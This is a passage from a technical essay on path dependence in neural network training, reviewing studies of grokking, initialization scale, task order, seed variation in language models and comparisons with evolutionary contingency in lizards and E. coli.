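The exceptions make more sense if agreement between runs depends both on distance from the training data and on how strongly training favours one rule over its rivals. When one rule is much easier to learn, as "go right" seems to be in CoinRun, every run learns it and the runs agree even where the rule is wrong. When two rules are about equally easy, chance determines which one each run learns, and the runs behave differently on an unfamiliar test. On this reading, rival rules for swapped sentences were about equally easy for the 100 copies of BERT to learn, while one rule for passives was much easier than the others. The same training process can therefore look highly path-dependent on one test and hardly path-dependent on another.

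This explanation is easy to fit after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to measure how easily a network learns each rule on its own, then predict which unfamiliar questions the runs will answer differently. They would also have to vary the pretraining as well as the fine-tuning, because all of the BERT copies began from one set of pretrained weights. McCoy and colleagues suspected that copies with separate pretraining would differ even more.

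## Experiments on whether longer training erases early history

Two training runs may end up different because both stopped before a late feature, like E in Hebbar and Hubinger's diagrams, could erase the difference. To test this, researchers have to give networks different early histories, then train them identically for a long time and see what differences remain.

### Grokking

In grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022, a network fits its training data quickly, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly starts getting them right. For example, addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, has 12,769 possible sums. A network trained on 70% of these sums can soon memorise their answers while still failing on the other 30%. If training continues on the same 70%, the network may eventually learn a method that works for all the sums.

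Hubinger cited grokking as evidence for low path dependence, and some theoretical work fits this reading. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) analyses a network that learns to imitate a known function and describes all its weights as specialised to that function after grokking.

Most studies of grokking compare a network with an earlier version of itself. They show low consistency over time, since little about the later network can be predicted from the memorising one. Showing high consistency between runs would require comparing at least two networks with different histories. Full accuracy in both wouldn't show that they were alike inside, since networks that use the clock and pizza algorithms give the same answers but compute them differently.

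An abstract for an American Physical Society talk by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, *Same features, different encodings*, proposed a more direct test. It compared networks that grokked with networks that learned the same task steadily, and presented this as a study of path dependence. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives fuller results. The team kept the data, network design and regularisation fixed and changed only the scale of the starting weights. Accuracy on training and test data rose together when the starting weights were small, but the network grokked when they were large. The team counted a network as grokking if, after fitting the training data, it took longer to do well on test data than it had taken to fit the training data.

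One of their tasks came from physics. The network received a 16 × 16 grid of arrows pointing up or down and had to classify the pattern as ordered or disordered. It could use the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring arrows point in opposite directions, or its magnetisation, the overall balance of up and down arrows. The team included ordered grids with unusually low magnetisation to make energy the better guide. Whether a network had grokked or learned steadily, every neuron in its final layer tracked the energy almost perfectly.

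The other task was addition modulo 113. Both the grokked and the steady networks represented numbers as positions on circles, with each neuron responding mainly to one frequency. A measure of this concentration averaged 0.43 for the grokked networks and 0.53 for the steady ones. A neuron scores 0.5 if it splits its weight evenly between the sine and cosine of one frequency. The measure doesn't show how a network combines its circles, so it probably couldn't distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm.

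The networks differed more in how compactly they stored these features. To measure this, Manning-Coe and colleagues deleted the smallest weights in each layer and checked how quickly accuracy fell. In the addition task, networks that had learned steadily from very small starting weights could lose far more of their weights than grokked networks could. In the most extreme case, which also used stronger weight decay, removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy by 5%. The starting scale therefore had a lasting effect on the networks that their accuracy didn't reflect. But this effect disappeared when the team raised the batch size from 64 to 200, and the physics task showed no clear relation between starting scale and compressibility.

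The task also affected what happened during the long wait before grokking. In the addition task, the neurons' frequencies kept getting sharper even though accuracy wasn't improving. In the physics task, the team found no sign of progress inside the network. Its weights mostly shrank towards zero, as expected from weight decay. According to Manning-Coe and colleagues' abstract, the time to grok appears to follow a power law in the strength of weight decay, across more than a ten-thousandfold range. So the number of epochs a network needs to leave its early solution depends heavily on a setting the developer chooses.

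### The scale of the starting weights

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* directly tests whether more epochs remove the influence of the starting scale. The researchers trained 6,250 copies of ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. They combined 25 starting scales with five optimizers (algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes), five batch sizes and ten seeds. Every run lasted 300 epochs and began with the same low learning rate. For each combination of optimizer and batch size, they measured initialization memory as a spread in test accuracy.

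With batches of 128, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gave the 26.5-point spread described earlier. The spread was only 4.3 points with Adam, 4.0 with Muon, and 4.7 with AdamW, which adds weight decay to Adam. The Adam runs had no weight decay, so some other property of Adam must have reduced the spread.

Training with SGD for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 hardly reduced the spread. With batches of 16, it fell from 22.8 points to 21.9, and with batches of 128 it stayed at about 26. The long runs used a single seed, but accuracy in the shorter SGD runs varied by less than a point between seeds, so the choice of seed is unlikely to explain the result.

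A standard recipe for this kind of network removed the difference. It combined a learning rate 100 times higher with momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), weight decay and random changes to the pictures. With batches of 128, the networks reached 94.2% accuracy from both the smallest and the largest starting scales, the only two tested with this recipe. With batches of 16, training was unstable, and some runs never fully recovered from a bad first epoch.

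The networks use batch normalisation, which may explain why the starting scale mattered so much under plain SGD. Batch normalisation rescales the activity in each layer, so multiplying a layer's weights by 25 hardly changes what the layer computes but makes the gradient 25 times smaller. Because the weights are also 25 times larger, each step changes them by a proportion 625 times smaller. This explanation is inferred from the networks' design and is not a finding of the paper, but it would help explain why Adam, which largely compensates for the size of gradients, depended less on the starting scale. If it is correct, the experiment is better evidence about the effects of an effectively low learning rate than about the effects of chance events early in training.

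### Why epochs are the wrong unit

The researchers propose three running totals, or clocks, to replace the number of epochs:

- SGD noise: T = (1/b) · Σ η²
- weight decay: T = λ · Σ η
- adaptive optimizers such as Adam: T = Σ η

η is the learning rate at each step, b is the batch size, λ is the strength of weight decay, and each sum runs over all the steps so far. The formulas come from simple linear networks like the two-weight example uvx, where they describe how quickly each force shrinks u² − v² from its starting value.

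The same number of epochs can advance the SGD clock by very different amounts, depending on the learning rate and batch size. With 40,000 training images and batches of 128, 300 epochs contain 93,750 steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, the clock reaches only 93,750 × 0.001² / 128, or about 0.0007. After 5,000 epochs it reaches only 0.012, which would explain why the longer runs made so little difference. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 16, the clock reaches about 4.7 in 300 epochs, and the measured spread was 9.7 points. Reaching 4.7 at the original settings would take about 1.9 million epochs.

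The weight-decay clock can be checked against a set of SGD runs that all used batches of 128 and lasted 300 epochs:

| Learning rate η | Weight decay λ | Weight-decay clock | Spread in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 26.5 points |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 23.8 points |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.47 | 21.1 points |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 18.5 points |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 17.4 points |
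| 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.7 | 0.9 points |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 9.4 | 0.3 points |

The two settings that bring the clock to 0.94 have very different learning rates and weight decay, yet their spreads differ by only about a point. The clock values ignore the gradual lowering of the learning rate during each run, and including it would roughly halve them. Many of these results come from one seed, and the researchers describe the clocks as a way to organise their findings rather than a theorem about real networks. When they plotted sensitivity to the starting scale against the clocks, the curves for different batch sizes lined up only approximately.

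### Reversed task orders

The starting scale is an unusual kind of history because it is set before training begins. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, instead varied the order of learning in pairs of small image networks with identical starting weights. One network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 for ten epochs and then on 5 to 9 for ten epochs, while the other did the reverse. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order.

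Without this last phase, the comparison would mostly measure forgetting, because a network that has just trained on 5 to 9 tends to do badly on 0 to 4. Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks had at least 97% test accuracy and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 steps of shared training.

He compared the networks' internal representations by averaging their CKA similarity over two layers and subtracting the result from 1, so a score of 0 would mean equivalent representations. The matched pairs averaged 0.139 and ranged from 0.103 to 0.212. They also gave different answers on about 3% of images.

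That 3% disagreement is large for networks this accurate. After 10,000 steps, the two groups of networks had average error rates of about 1.4% and 1.5%, so on average a pair could disagree on at most 2.9% of the images. They disagreed on 2.7%. If the error rates and the disagreement were measured on the same images, the two networks in a pair made almost entirely different mistakes, unlike the 100 copies of BERT, whose mistakes on familiar data mostly fell on the same examples.

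More shared training didn't bring the representations together. In five new pairs, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 after 50,000, or about 128 passes through the shared data. The increase was too uncertain for Mutlu to claim that the networks were moving further apart, but the score showed no sign of falling towards zero. Accuracy differed by only 0.18 points on average, but disagreement was still 2.9%.

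The networks held much the same information but arranged it differently. Mutlu froze them and trained new output layers on their internal activity. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the two training histories gave results equivalent to within half a percentage point. With 50 examples per digit, the networks trained first on 0 to 4 scored about 0.6 points higher. A network's history might affect how easily it learns something new from a few examples, even when its present accuracy looks the same.

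The effect also appeared in another five pairs whose early tasks both used all ten digits instead of separate sets, upright in one task and rotated by 90° in the other. All five pairs matched in accuracy, with an average score of 0.162.

Mutlu also tested whether neurons switched off early in training were a possible cause. The networks used ReLU neurons, which output zero and receive no gradient when their input is negative, so a neuron that early training has switched off for every image may never recover. LeakyReLU neurons still respond slightly to negative inputs and can keep learning. Switching to them lowered the score after 50,000 steps from 0.155 to 0.115 and cut disagreement from 2.6% to 1.4%. The score fell in all five pairs, but with so few pairs, standard significance tests didn't confirm the difference in scores.

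The study has one author and tested only small networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST without weight decay. It also omits an important control, the scores for pairs of networks that learned the tasks in the same order but differed in some trivial way. Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training can send two copies of a network into different basins. Any early disturbance might therefore produce a score of 0.139, in which case the score would show that the networks diverged but not that they retained anything specific about task order.

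### Telling which order a language model received

Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, looked for a trace of one particular order in the weights of language models. Suppose a model takes one gradient step on text from source A, then one on text from source B. The first step moves the weights by −ηg_A, where g_A is the gradient for A. Because the weights have moved, the gradient for B is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A, where H_B describes how B's gradient changes as the weights move. Working through the opposite order in the same way and subtracting gives

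θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

An example with a single weight w illustrates this. Let the loss for A be ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and the loss for B be ½(w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. Starting from w = 0 with η = 0.1, a step on A takes w to 0.1, and a step on B then takes it to −0.01. In the opposite order, w ends at 0.01. Each step moves w by about 0.1, but reversing the order changes the result by only 0.02, as the formula predicts.

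For a real model, Sweeney could use the formula to calculate a direction in weight space from the original model and the two sources. He trained one copy in each order and checked whether the difference between their weights pointed in the predicted direction or the opposite one. Across four models with one to eight billion weights, this correctly identified which copy had received which order in 66 of 72 cases, or 92%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

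The test was easier than it may sound, because each copy had taken only one small SGD step per source and the method relied on having both copies, the original model, and the two candidate sources. Given only one of the copies, it did no better than chance on three of the four models and was right 78% of the time on the fourth.

The order also had a small effect on the models' predictions, concentrated on particular tokens (words and word fragments). For code and legal text, digits made up nearly half of the 20 most affected tokens. When training one of the models, Sweeney gave less weight to the ten tokens that contributed most to the difference in loss between the two orders. This removed a median of 32% of that difference, while doing the same to other, equally common tokens had almost no effect.

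The trace in the weights faded quickly. In 20 runs, both copies then trained on identical batches from a third source. Eighteen of the runs began with a clear trace, meaning a difference in the predicted direction. In those 18, the median share remaining was 27% after four steps, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen. In some runs the difference reversed direction, and in two of these a large reversed component remained after four steps. These figures cover only the part of the difference along the original direction. The copies may have stayed just as far apart in other directions, as Speck and Shepard's copies of GPT-2 did long after the effect of a single passage had become undetectable.

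Weight decay almost certainly didn't cause the fading, although this too is an inference. Even at a typical strength of 0.01, it would shrink the weights by only about 0.01% over sixteen steps at this learning rate. Ordinary gradient steps are a more likely cause. A step on a third source C turns a small difference D between the copies into approximately D − ηH_C D. This shrinks D in directions where the loss on C curves steeply upwards, and reverses it where the curvature exceeds 1/η.

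### What removed each trace

The three studies started from different kinds of history and looked for traces in different places:

| Study | Early difference | Where the trace appeared | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* | Scale of the starting weights | Test accuracy | Adam, higher learning rates, smaller batches and weight decay |
| Mutlu | Order of two ten-epoch tasks | Internal representations and individual answers | LeakyReLU neurons, partly |
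| Sweeney | Order of two single steps | Weights, and predictions of certain words | A few more steps on other text |

A single figure for how quickly an optimizer erases history would be misleading, because an optimizer can remove one trace of that history while strengthening another. Adam made the starting scale matter much less, but it makes the order of the data matter more when the learning rate is low. In earlier measurements that Sweeney cites, halving the learning rate cut the effect of order to about a quarter under SGD but only to about half under AdamW. This happens because Adam updates its running averages of past gradients at every step, however small the step.

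None of the three studies tested whether networks with different histories apply different rules to unfamiliar inputs, which is what matters most for alignment. The large spread under plain SGD does show that a trace of early training can affect how well a network handles new images of a familiar kind.

The persistence in Mutlu's networks may be due to the absence of weight decay. The linear example, the grokking results and the runs with different starting scales make this plausible, but it remains an inference, because he didn't repeat the experiment with weight decay. There is also reason to doubt it, because weight decay doesn't favour either of two solutions whose weights are the same size. It favours smaller weights, so it can remove a memorising solution that needs larger weights than a general one. But in the two-weight network uvx, both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) fit the data, and weight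 decay shrinks them equally without moving the network from one to the other. These two solutions compute the same function, but in a larger network, two solutions of equal size might compute different functions.

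## Evidence from larger models and datasets

Most of the networks described so far are tiny by current standards, and their path dependence might disappear in larger ones. Yang and Hu proved that seeds stop mattering in certain infinitely wide networks, Kwok and colleagues found that a wider network was more stable to small changes, and the barriers that Ainsworth and colleagues measured between reordered image networks shrank with width. A larger dataset should also reduce path dependence, because it rules out more of the functions that training could produce. But the measures of path dependence don't all change with size in the same way.

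A smaller spread in test accuracy doesn't always mean that a network depends less on the scale of its starting weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* concludes that depth makes this dependence worse, even though the spread under plain SGD fell from 26.5 points for ResNet-9 to 24.2 for ResNet-56 and 20.4 for ResNet-110. When the starting weights were large, the deeper networks increasingly failed to fit even their training data.

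### Fifty pretraining runs

Pythia is a family of open language models with published checkpoints. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of ten seeds per size. Every run trained for 143,000 steps on the same 300 billion tokens of text. The seed determined both the starting weights and how the documents were shuffled and packed into batches.

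Accuracy was consistent across runs of the same model size. On four tests where all the models scored above chance, only two of the 50 runs ended more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both runs trained models with 410 million weights, and both had loss spikes during training.

The individual answers agreed much less. The team measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

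κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer, and c is the share expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, agreement (κ) with the original run peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there for the remaining 133,000 steps, over 90% of training. If there are four options and the models choose each equally often, c is 0.25, so a κ of 0.5 means the two runs give the same answer on 62.5% of questions.

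Over the same period, each run's answers moved steadily closer to its own final answers while consistency between runs stayed flat, as the high path-dependence view would predict. But the models were weak, and some of their disagreements may reflect different guesses rather than different rules. Van der Wal and colleagues also suspect that consistency between runs peaked early because all the models were choosing the same wrong default answers.

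The two outliers deviated from the other runs long before their scores dropped. The team sorted the checkpoints into five states using statistics such as the size and variance of the weights. Stable runs passed through the states in order, while the outliers entered one of the states too early and later returned to a previous one. These differences were clear in hindsight but of little use for forecasting, because predicting final performance reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

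The timing of these states was not more regular in larger models either. With 160 million weights, every run left its first state at about step 2,000. With 410 million, runs left it at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of about 22,600 steps, even excluding outliers.

Other results were more consistent across sizes. The team trained simple classifiers to predict linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal activity. The classifiers' scores over the models' training had an average correlation of 0.99 between model sizes. This only modestly supports using small models to study larger ones, because any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly.

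### How seeds separate and reconverge

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, took five of the ten seeds at each size and compared the probabilities they gave to every possible next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' predictions p and q:

KL(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) · log[p(s)/q(s)]

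The sum covers every possible token s, and the result is zero when the predictions are identical. Near-ties between words hardly affect this measure, so it reflects real disagreement better than Liu and colleagues' count of changed top predictions.

Agreement between seeds went through four phases:

| Training steps | What the models were learning | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost nothing; all tokens had similar probabilities | Nearly constant |
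| 16 to 256 | How common each token is, regardless of context | Rose sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | How to use context | Fell sharply |
| After 2,000 | Better use of context | Rose slowly, and faster in larger models |

The loss fell throughout, even while the seeds' predictions were diverging. To see how this can happen, suppose a certain sentence continues with "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time. Two models that ignore context each give both words a probability of 10%, so their average loss is 2.30 and the divergence between them is zero. Later, one gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%, while the other does the reverse. Each model's average loss is now 0.78, but the divergence between them has risen to 0.34. If both learned the true probabilities, the divergence would return to zero.

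The larger models made more progress towards that point. The smallest models were about as far apart after training as before it, so Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions. The effect of size may be stronger than their results show, because their five seeds include seed 3, which is apparently one of the two outliers at 410 million weights and would make the largest model look less consistent.

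On average, this measure supports the idea that path dependence shrinks with model size, but the results varied widely between words. Models trained from different seeds agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the", and less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended training further apart than they began. This is partly because untrained models agree trivially, having learned nothing, but the later reconvergence also did not fully reverse the earlier divergence.

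Average loss is a poor guide to these cases because each kind of text counts only in proportion to how often it occurs. If one kind of context supplies one token in 100,000, and two runs differ in loss by 3 on those tokens, their average losses differ by only 0.00003. Inputs that never occur in the data don't count at all. A larger model trained on more text gets closer to the true probabilities wherever the text is plentiful, which forces runs to agree there. On rare or unfamiliar inputs, runs will agree only if their inductive bias leads them all to the same rule.

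These results don't isolate the effect of a larger dataset, because every Pythia model trained on the same amount of text. Comparing early and late checkpoints is the nearest substitute, but the learning rate also changed during training.

### Induction heads and ossification

Some internal structures seem to form in every training run. One example is the induction head, a part of a language model that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. Once a text has mentioned "Ana Ruiz", the head makes "Ruiz" more likely the next time "Ana" appears. Induction heads form suddenly and at around the same point in training in models of many sizes and several designs. A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* who had worked on this finding called it "a mark against path dependence".

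According to earlier work that van der Wal and colleagues cite, that point comes at about 2.5 billion tokens, or roughly step 1,200 for Pythia. They also cite a study that found several other kinds of circuit forming in Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion tokens, regardless of model size.

This is good evidence that the order of learning is partly predictable. It doesn't show that the resulting models are alike, since induction heads form at about the time when Pythia models trained from different seeds differ most in how they use context. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that the heads then help to stabilise training, but their only evidence for this is that the models slowly begin to reconverge as they get better at using long contexts. The commenter added, from informal experience, that the time at which the heads form is very sensitive to how a model encodes the positions of words,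 so a process can be consistent across model sizes and still depend on a detail of the setup.

Another commenter pointed to contrary evidence in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), which describes "ossification", where pretraining makes a model worse at learning from later data. This is path dependence because the harm from earlier training lasts, but it differs from variation between seeds, since every seed could ossify in the same way. In forking experiments by Kwok and colleagues, however, longer pretraining sometimes made it easier for a small perturbation to send fine-tuning into a different basin, so the term is misleading if it is taken to mean that more pretraining always makes a model harder to change.

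### Recovering the seed from a finished model

The starting weights can leave a trace that ordinary tests would not detect. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave random strings of tokens to untrained language models with a vocabulary of about 50,000. If predictions were spread evenly, each token would be the top prediction for about 0.002% of inputs. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, one token was the top prediction for up to 10.2%. The model favoured this token at every input length tested, but a model initialised with another seed favoured a different one.

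The network's design causes the bias. Its neurons let positive signals through and mostly block negative ones, so every input's representation shifts in a shared direction. Attention layers then average over the tokens in the input, which cancels much of what is specific to each token and leaves the shared part. The random weights determine the direction, and therefore which tokens the model favours. The bias was stronger in the larger of two GPT-2-style models. It was barely present in a small Llama-style model, where no token ranked first for more than 0.09% of inputs.

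Training changes these preferences but does not completely erase them. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens. They gave random inputs to a trained model and an untrained one, then checked whether the two ranked the inputs similarly on certain outputs. All four trained models matched their own starting weights at the 1% significance level. Li and colleagues report that four mismatched pairs did not, although all the models had trained on the same text in the same order.

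The surviving correlation was only about 0.006. On Kendall's τ, the rank correlation used in the team's test, this would mean that two models put a random pair of inputs in the same order 50.3% of the time instead of 50%. The correlation levelled off during training without fading to zero, so the seed's influence is real but extremely weak by this measure. Because the inputs were noise, the result is little evidence of how the models would handle an unfamiliar but meaningful request.

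Traces of training history also appear in the text that models write. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on identical data could be distinguished by their output, even when only the starting weights or only the data order differed. The influence of the starting weights was prominent early on and gradually declined.

Neither result shows what happens to a seed's trace in a large trained model. Li and colleagues tested models with 7 billion weights, but they compared Llama-2-7B with models fine-tuned from it. Those models share all of its pretraining as well as its seed, so either could explain a match.

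### Runs that split near a capability threshold

Ten seeds are too few to reveal the shape of a distribution. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. One-layer networks failed at any width. Once the networks had three layers, the runs split abruptly into one group that did well and another that did badly. As the networks grew further, the share of runs that did well gradually increased. Someone who trained a single network at each size could see a sudden jump in ability, at a size that depended on the seed.

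A simplified version shows how the variation depends on scale. Suppose a share p of runs learns a skill perfectly and the rest don't learn it at all. The average score is then 100p, and the standard deviation between runs is 100√(p(1 − p)):

| Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 |
| 20% | 20 | 40 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 80 | 40 |
| 99% | 99 | 10 |

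The average rises smoothly, but in the middle rows no run scores near it. If larger models are more likely to succeed, runs first become less alike as models grow, and then more alike.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real language models. Training these from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, an open model, and continued training it on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In the version with 500 million weights, most of the 80 runs scored near zero when exam questions made up 5% of the mix. At 10%, some runs scored near zero while others reached at least 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, no run scored near zero. Much of this split reflected only whether a model had learned to answer in the required format.

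Every run of the 1.5-billion-weight model learned the format from the 10% mix. Runs of the larger model still split in the same way, but at lower shares of exam questions. Model size wasn't the only difference, since the larger model trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two.

In a grammar experiment, by contrast, the larger models differed more from one another. The models had to turn statements into questions, and two rules fitted all the training examples: move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, or move the first auxiliary to the front. For "The dog that can bark does sleep", the first rule gives "Does the dog that can bark sleep?" and the second gives "Can the dog that bark does sleep?" Three-layer models applied neither rule consistently, and their scores clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently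 applied the second rule, which is wrong.

Here larger models differed more between runs. With some seeds, the model still learned the wrong rule even when all the other sentences in the training data favoured the right one. These models were small and trained on artificial sentences, and much larger ones might all learn the right rule. Still, the result shows that path dependence does not always fall with model size.

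Average loss again did not reveal the differences between runs. In the experiments with Qwen2.5, the training loss across 80 seeds formed a single smooth peak, while the loss on exam questions formed clusters. Because the clusters appear in the loss, they are not just a result of marking answers as right or wrong.

If larger models behave similarly, their training runs would agree on skills well within the models' abilities and differ on those the models can only just learn. Two runs could then have nearly identical benchmark results but differ in their newest capabilities. This extrapolates from small or partly randomised models, and checking it would require training a large model many times.

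### The largest repeated runs

Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained ten copies of Llama-2-7B from different seeds on 210 billion tokens each. This is the largest set of repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues describe, but the intermediate checkpoints are not public. Zhao and colleagues cite this work as evidence that performance on unfamiliar data can vary between runs even at larger scales.

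Models with seven billion weights are far smaller than frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in 2020, already had 175 billion weights, 25 times as many as those models and over 400 times as many as the largest PolyPythias models. Developers of the most capable current models often don't publish the number of weights.

The main obstacle is the computation required to train large models repeatedly. For a fixed amount of text, training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so ten runs at 410 million weights take about as much computation as one run at 4.1 billion. A developer with enough computing resources for ten runs of a large model will usually prefer one run of a larger or better-trained model. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of limited computing resources, and Fehlauer and colleagues used only half of the available seeds for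 the same reason.

Even ten runs could easily miss a rare outcome. If 5% of runs produced a model with some unwanted property, ten runs would miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require 59 runs. That many runs are feasible if researchers randomise only a few layers or repeat only the fine-tuning, but all the copies then share one pretraining run, so they can't show variation that comes from pretraining.

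## The comparison with biological evolution

Developers rarely repeat their largest training runs, and biologists have only one history of life to study. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding that history and letting it run again. He expected very different forms of life each time, and doubted that "anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again". Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, drew the opposite conclusion from the many traits that have evolved more than once. He argued that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". Gould's position resembles the high path-dependence view of training, and Conway Morris's resembles the low path-dependence view.

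### Two meanings of contingency

Gould never formally defined what he called contingency. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) explain in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that, as the philosopher John Beatty pointed out, Gould described the replay in two different ways. Sometimes the replay starts from exactly the same state, and contingency means that the outcome is still unpredictable. At other times it starts with a tiny alteration, and contingency means that the outcome depends on what came before. The forking experiments of Frankle and colleagues correspond to the first version, and those of Kwok and colleagues to the second.

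An outcome can depend on history and still be predictable. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* describes bacterial populations that adapted in very similar ways, even though the value of a mutation often depended on which mutations had come earlier. Conversely, if a random event at the very end decided everything, the outcome would be unpredictable but wouldn't depend on anything that happened before that event.

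History can affect evolution because mutations interact, an effect biologists call epistasis. Suppose mutation M speeds up a cell's growth by 2% and mutation N speeds it up by 3%, whatever other mutations the cell has. A population that acquires both mutations ends up the same whichever comes first. But if N is harmful without M, a population that lacks M will probably lose N every time it appears. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* states that without epistasis there would be no meaningful contingency. The same relation appears in Hebbar and Hubinger's diagrams, where feature A helps feature C to form.

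### Repeated evolution

*Anolis* lizards are one of the best-studied cases of convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits. On Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, species that run along the ground have long legs, and species that live on twigs have short legs and tails. Jonathan Losos and his colleagues showed in 1998 that the twig lizards evolved separately on each island, rather than evolving once and then spreading. According to American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017), a lizard's closest relatives are usually the other types on its own island.

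Conway Morris collected many cases of convergent evolution, including some among microbes. In *Evolution*, he notes that bacteria and archaea, two very old branches of life, independently evolved the rotary motor that drives their swimming tails.

A list of traits that evolved repeatedly doesn't show how predictable evolution is, because it leaves out the cases where evolution didn't repeat itself. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times, but nobody knows how many other predators faced similar conditions without evolving them. Elephants and chameleons have no counterparts in other lineages. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, also criticises Conway Morris's survey as informal and unsystematic.

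Shared ancestry may explain part of the lizards' consistency too. Day geckos spread across islands in the Indian Ocean with apparently similar opportunities, but evolved a different set of body types. Blount, Lenski and Losos conclude that close relatives evolve in similar ways more often than distant ones, partly because they start with similar genes and patterns of development. The 100 copies of BERT are like close relatives because they share all their pretraining.

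### Twelve populations of bacteria

Richard Lenski began a more controlled test in 1988, with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* descended from a single cell line. Each population lives in its own flask of broth with a little glucose for food. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh broth, where it grows back over six or seven generations. Every 500 generations, they freeze samples that they can later revive.

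After more than 65,000 generations, all of the populations grow faster on glucose and have larger cells than their ancestor. Many acquired mutations in the same genes, though rarely the same change to the DNA.

The populations differed more in conditions they hadn't evolved in. After 2,000 generations, their changes in fitness varied about a hundred times more between populations on maltose and lactose than on glucose, the sugar they had evolved on. Similarly, the BERT copies differed more on unfamiliar sentence pairs.

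Researchers took one clone (a set of genetically identical cells) from each population, founded three new populations from it, and grew them on maltose for 1,000 generations. Their fitness on maltose, which had differed at the start, converged rapidly. In several later experiments of this kind, fitness converged while genetic differences remained, much as Mutlu's networks matched in accuracy but not in their internal representations.

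Blount, Lenski and Losos surveyed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species. Separate populations were usually most similar in overall fitness, less similar in particular traits and least similar in their genes. They chose the studies for their variety and didn't do a formal meta-analysis, so the survey can't show how large these differences typically are.

### Replaying the evolution of citrate use

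The broth also contains citrate, at about 12 times the concentration of glucose. *E. coli* normally can't grow on citrate when oxygen is present, because it doesn't make the protein that brings citrate into the cell. In one of the 12 populations, cells that could grow weakly on citrate appeared shortly before generation 31,500. Later, cells that grew better on citrate multiplied until the flask became visibly cloudy.

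The researchers at first suspected contamination. They discarded the population in January 2003 and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000, and the restarted population also turned cloudy within three weeks. This revealed little about contingency, because the trait had evolved before that sample was frozen.

There were two plausible explanations for why only one population had evolved the ability to use citrate. The trait might need a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, or it might need earlier mutations that only this population had accumulated. In the second case, citrate use should evolve again more often from later samples of the population than from earlier ones.

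In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested this by reviving cells from 16 points in the population's history and letting them evolve again in thousands of replays. Over nearly three years, Blount tested more than 40 trillion cells. Citrate use evolved again 17 times, always from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. Cells from later samples also acquired it at a much higher rate than the ancestor did. At least one mutation that made the trait more likely must therefore have appeared by generation 20,000.

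The early samples might still have been able to evolve citrate use. The researchers found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells or 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. When an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If each of these 17.4 trillion cells counts as a trial, the chance per cell could still have been as high as about one in six trillion. Later history clearly raised the probability, but the replays can't show that it started at zero.

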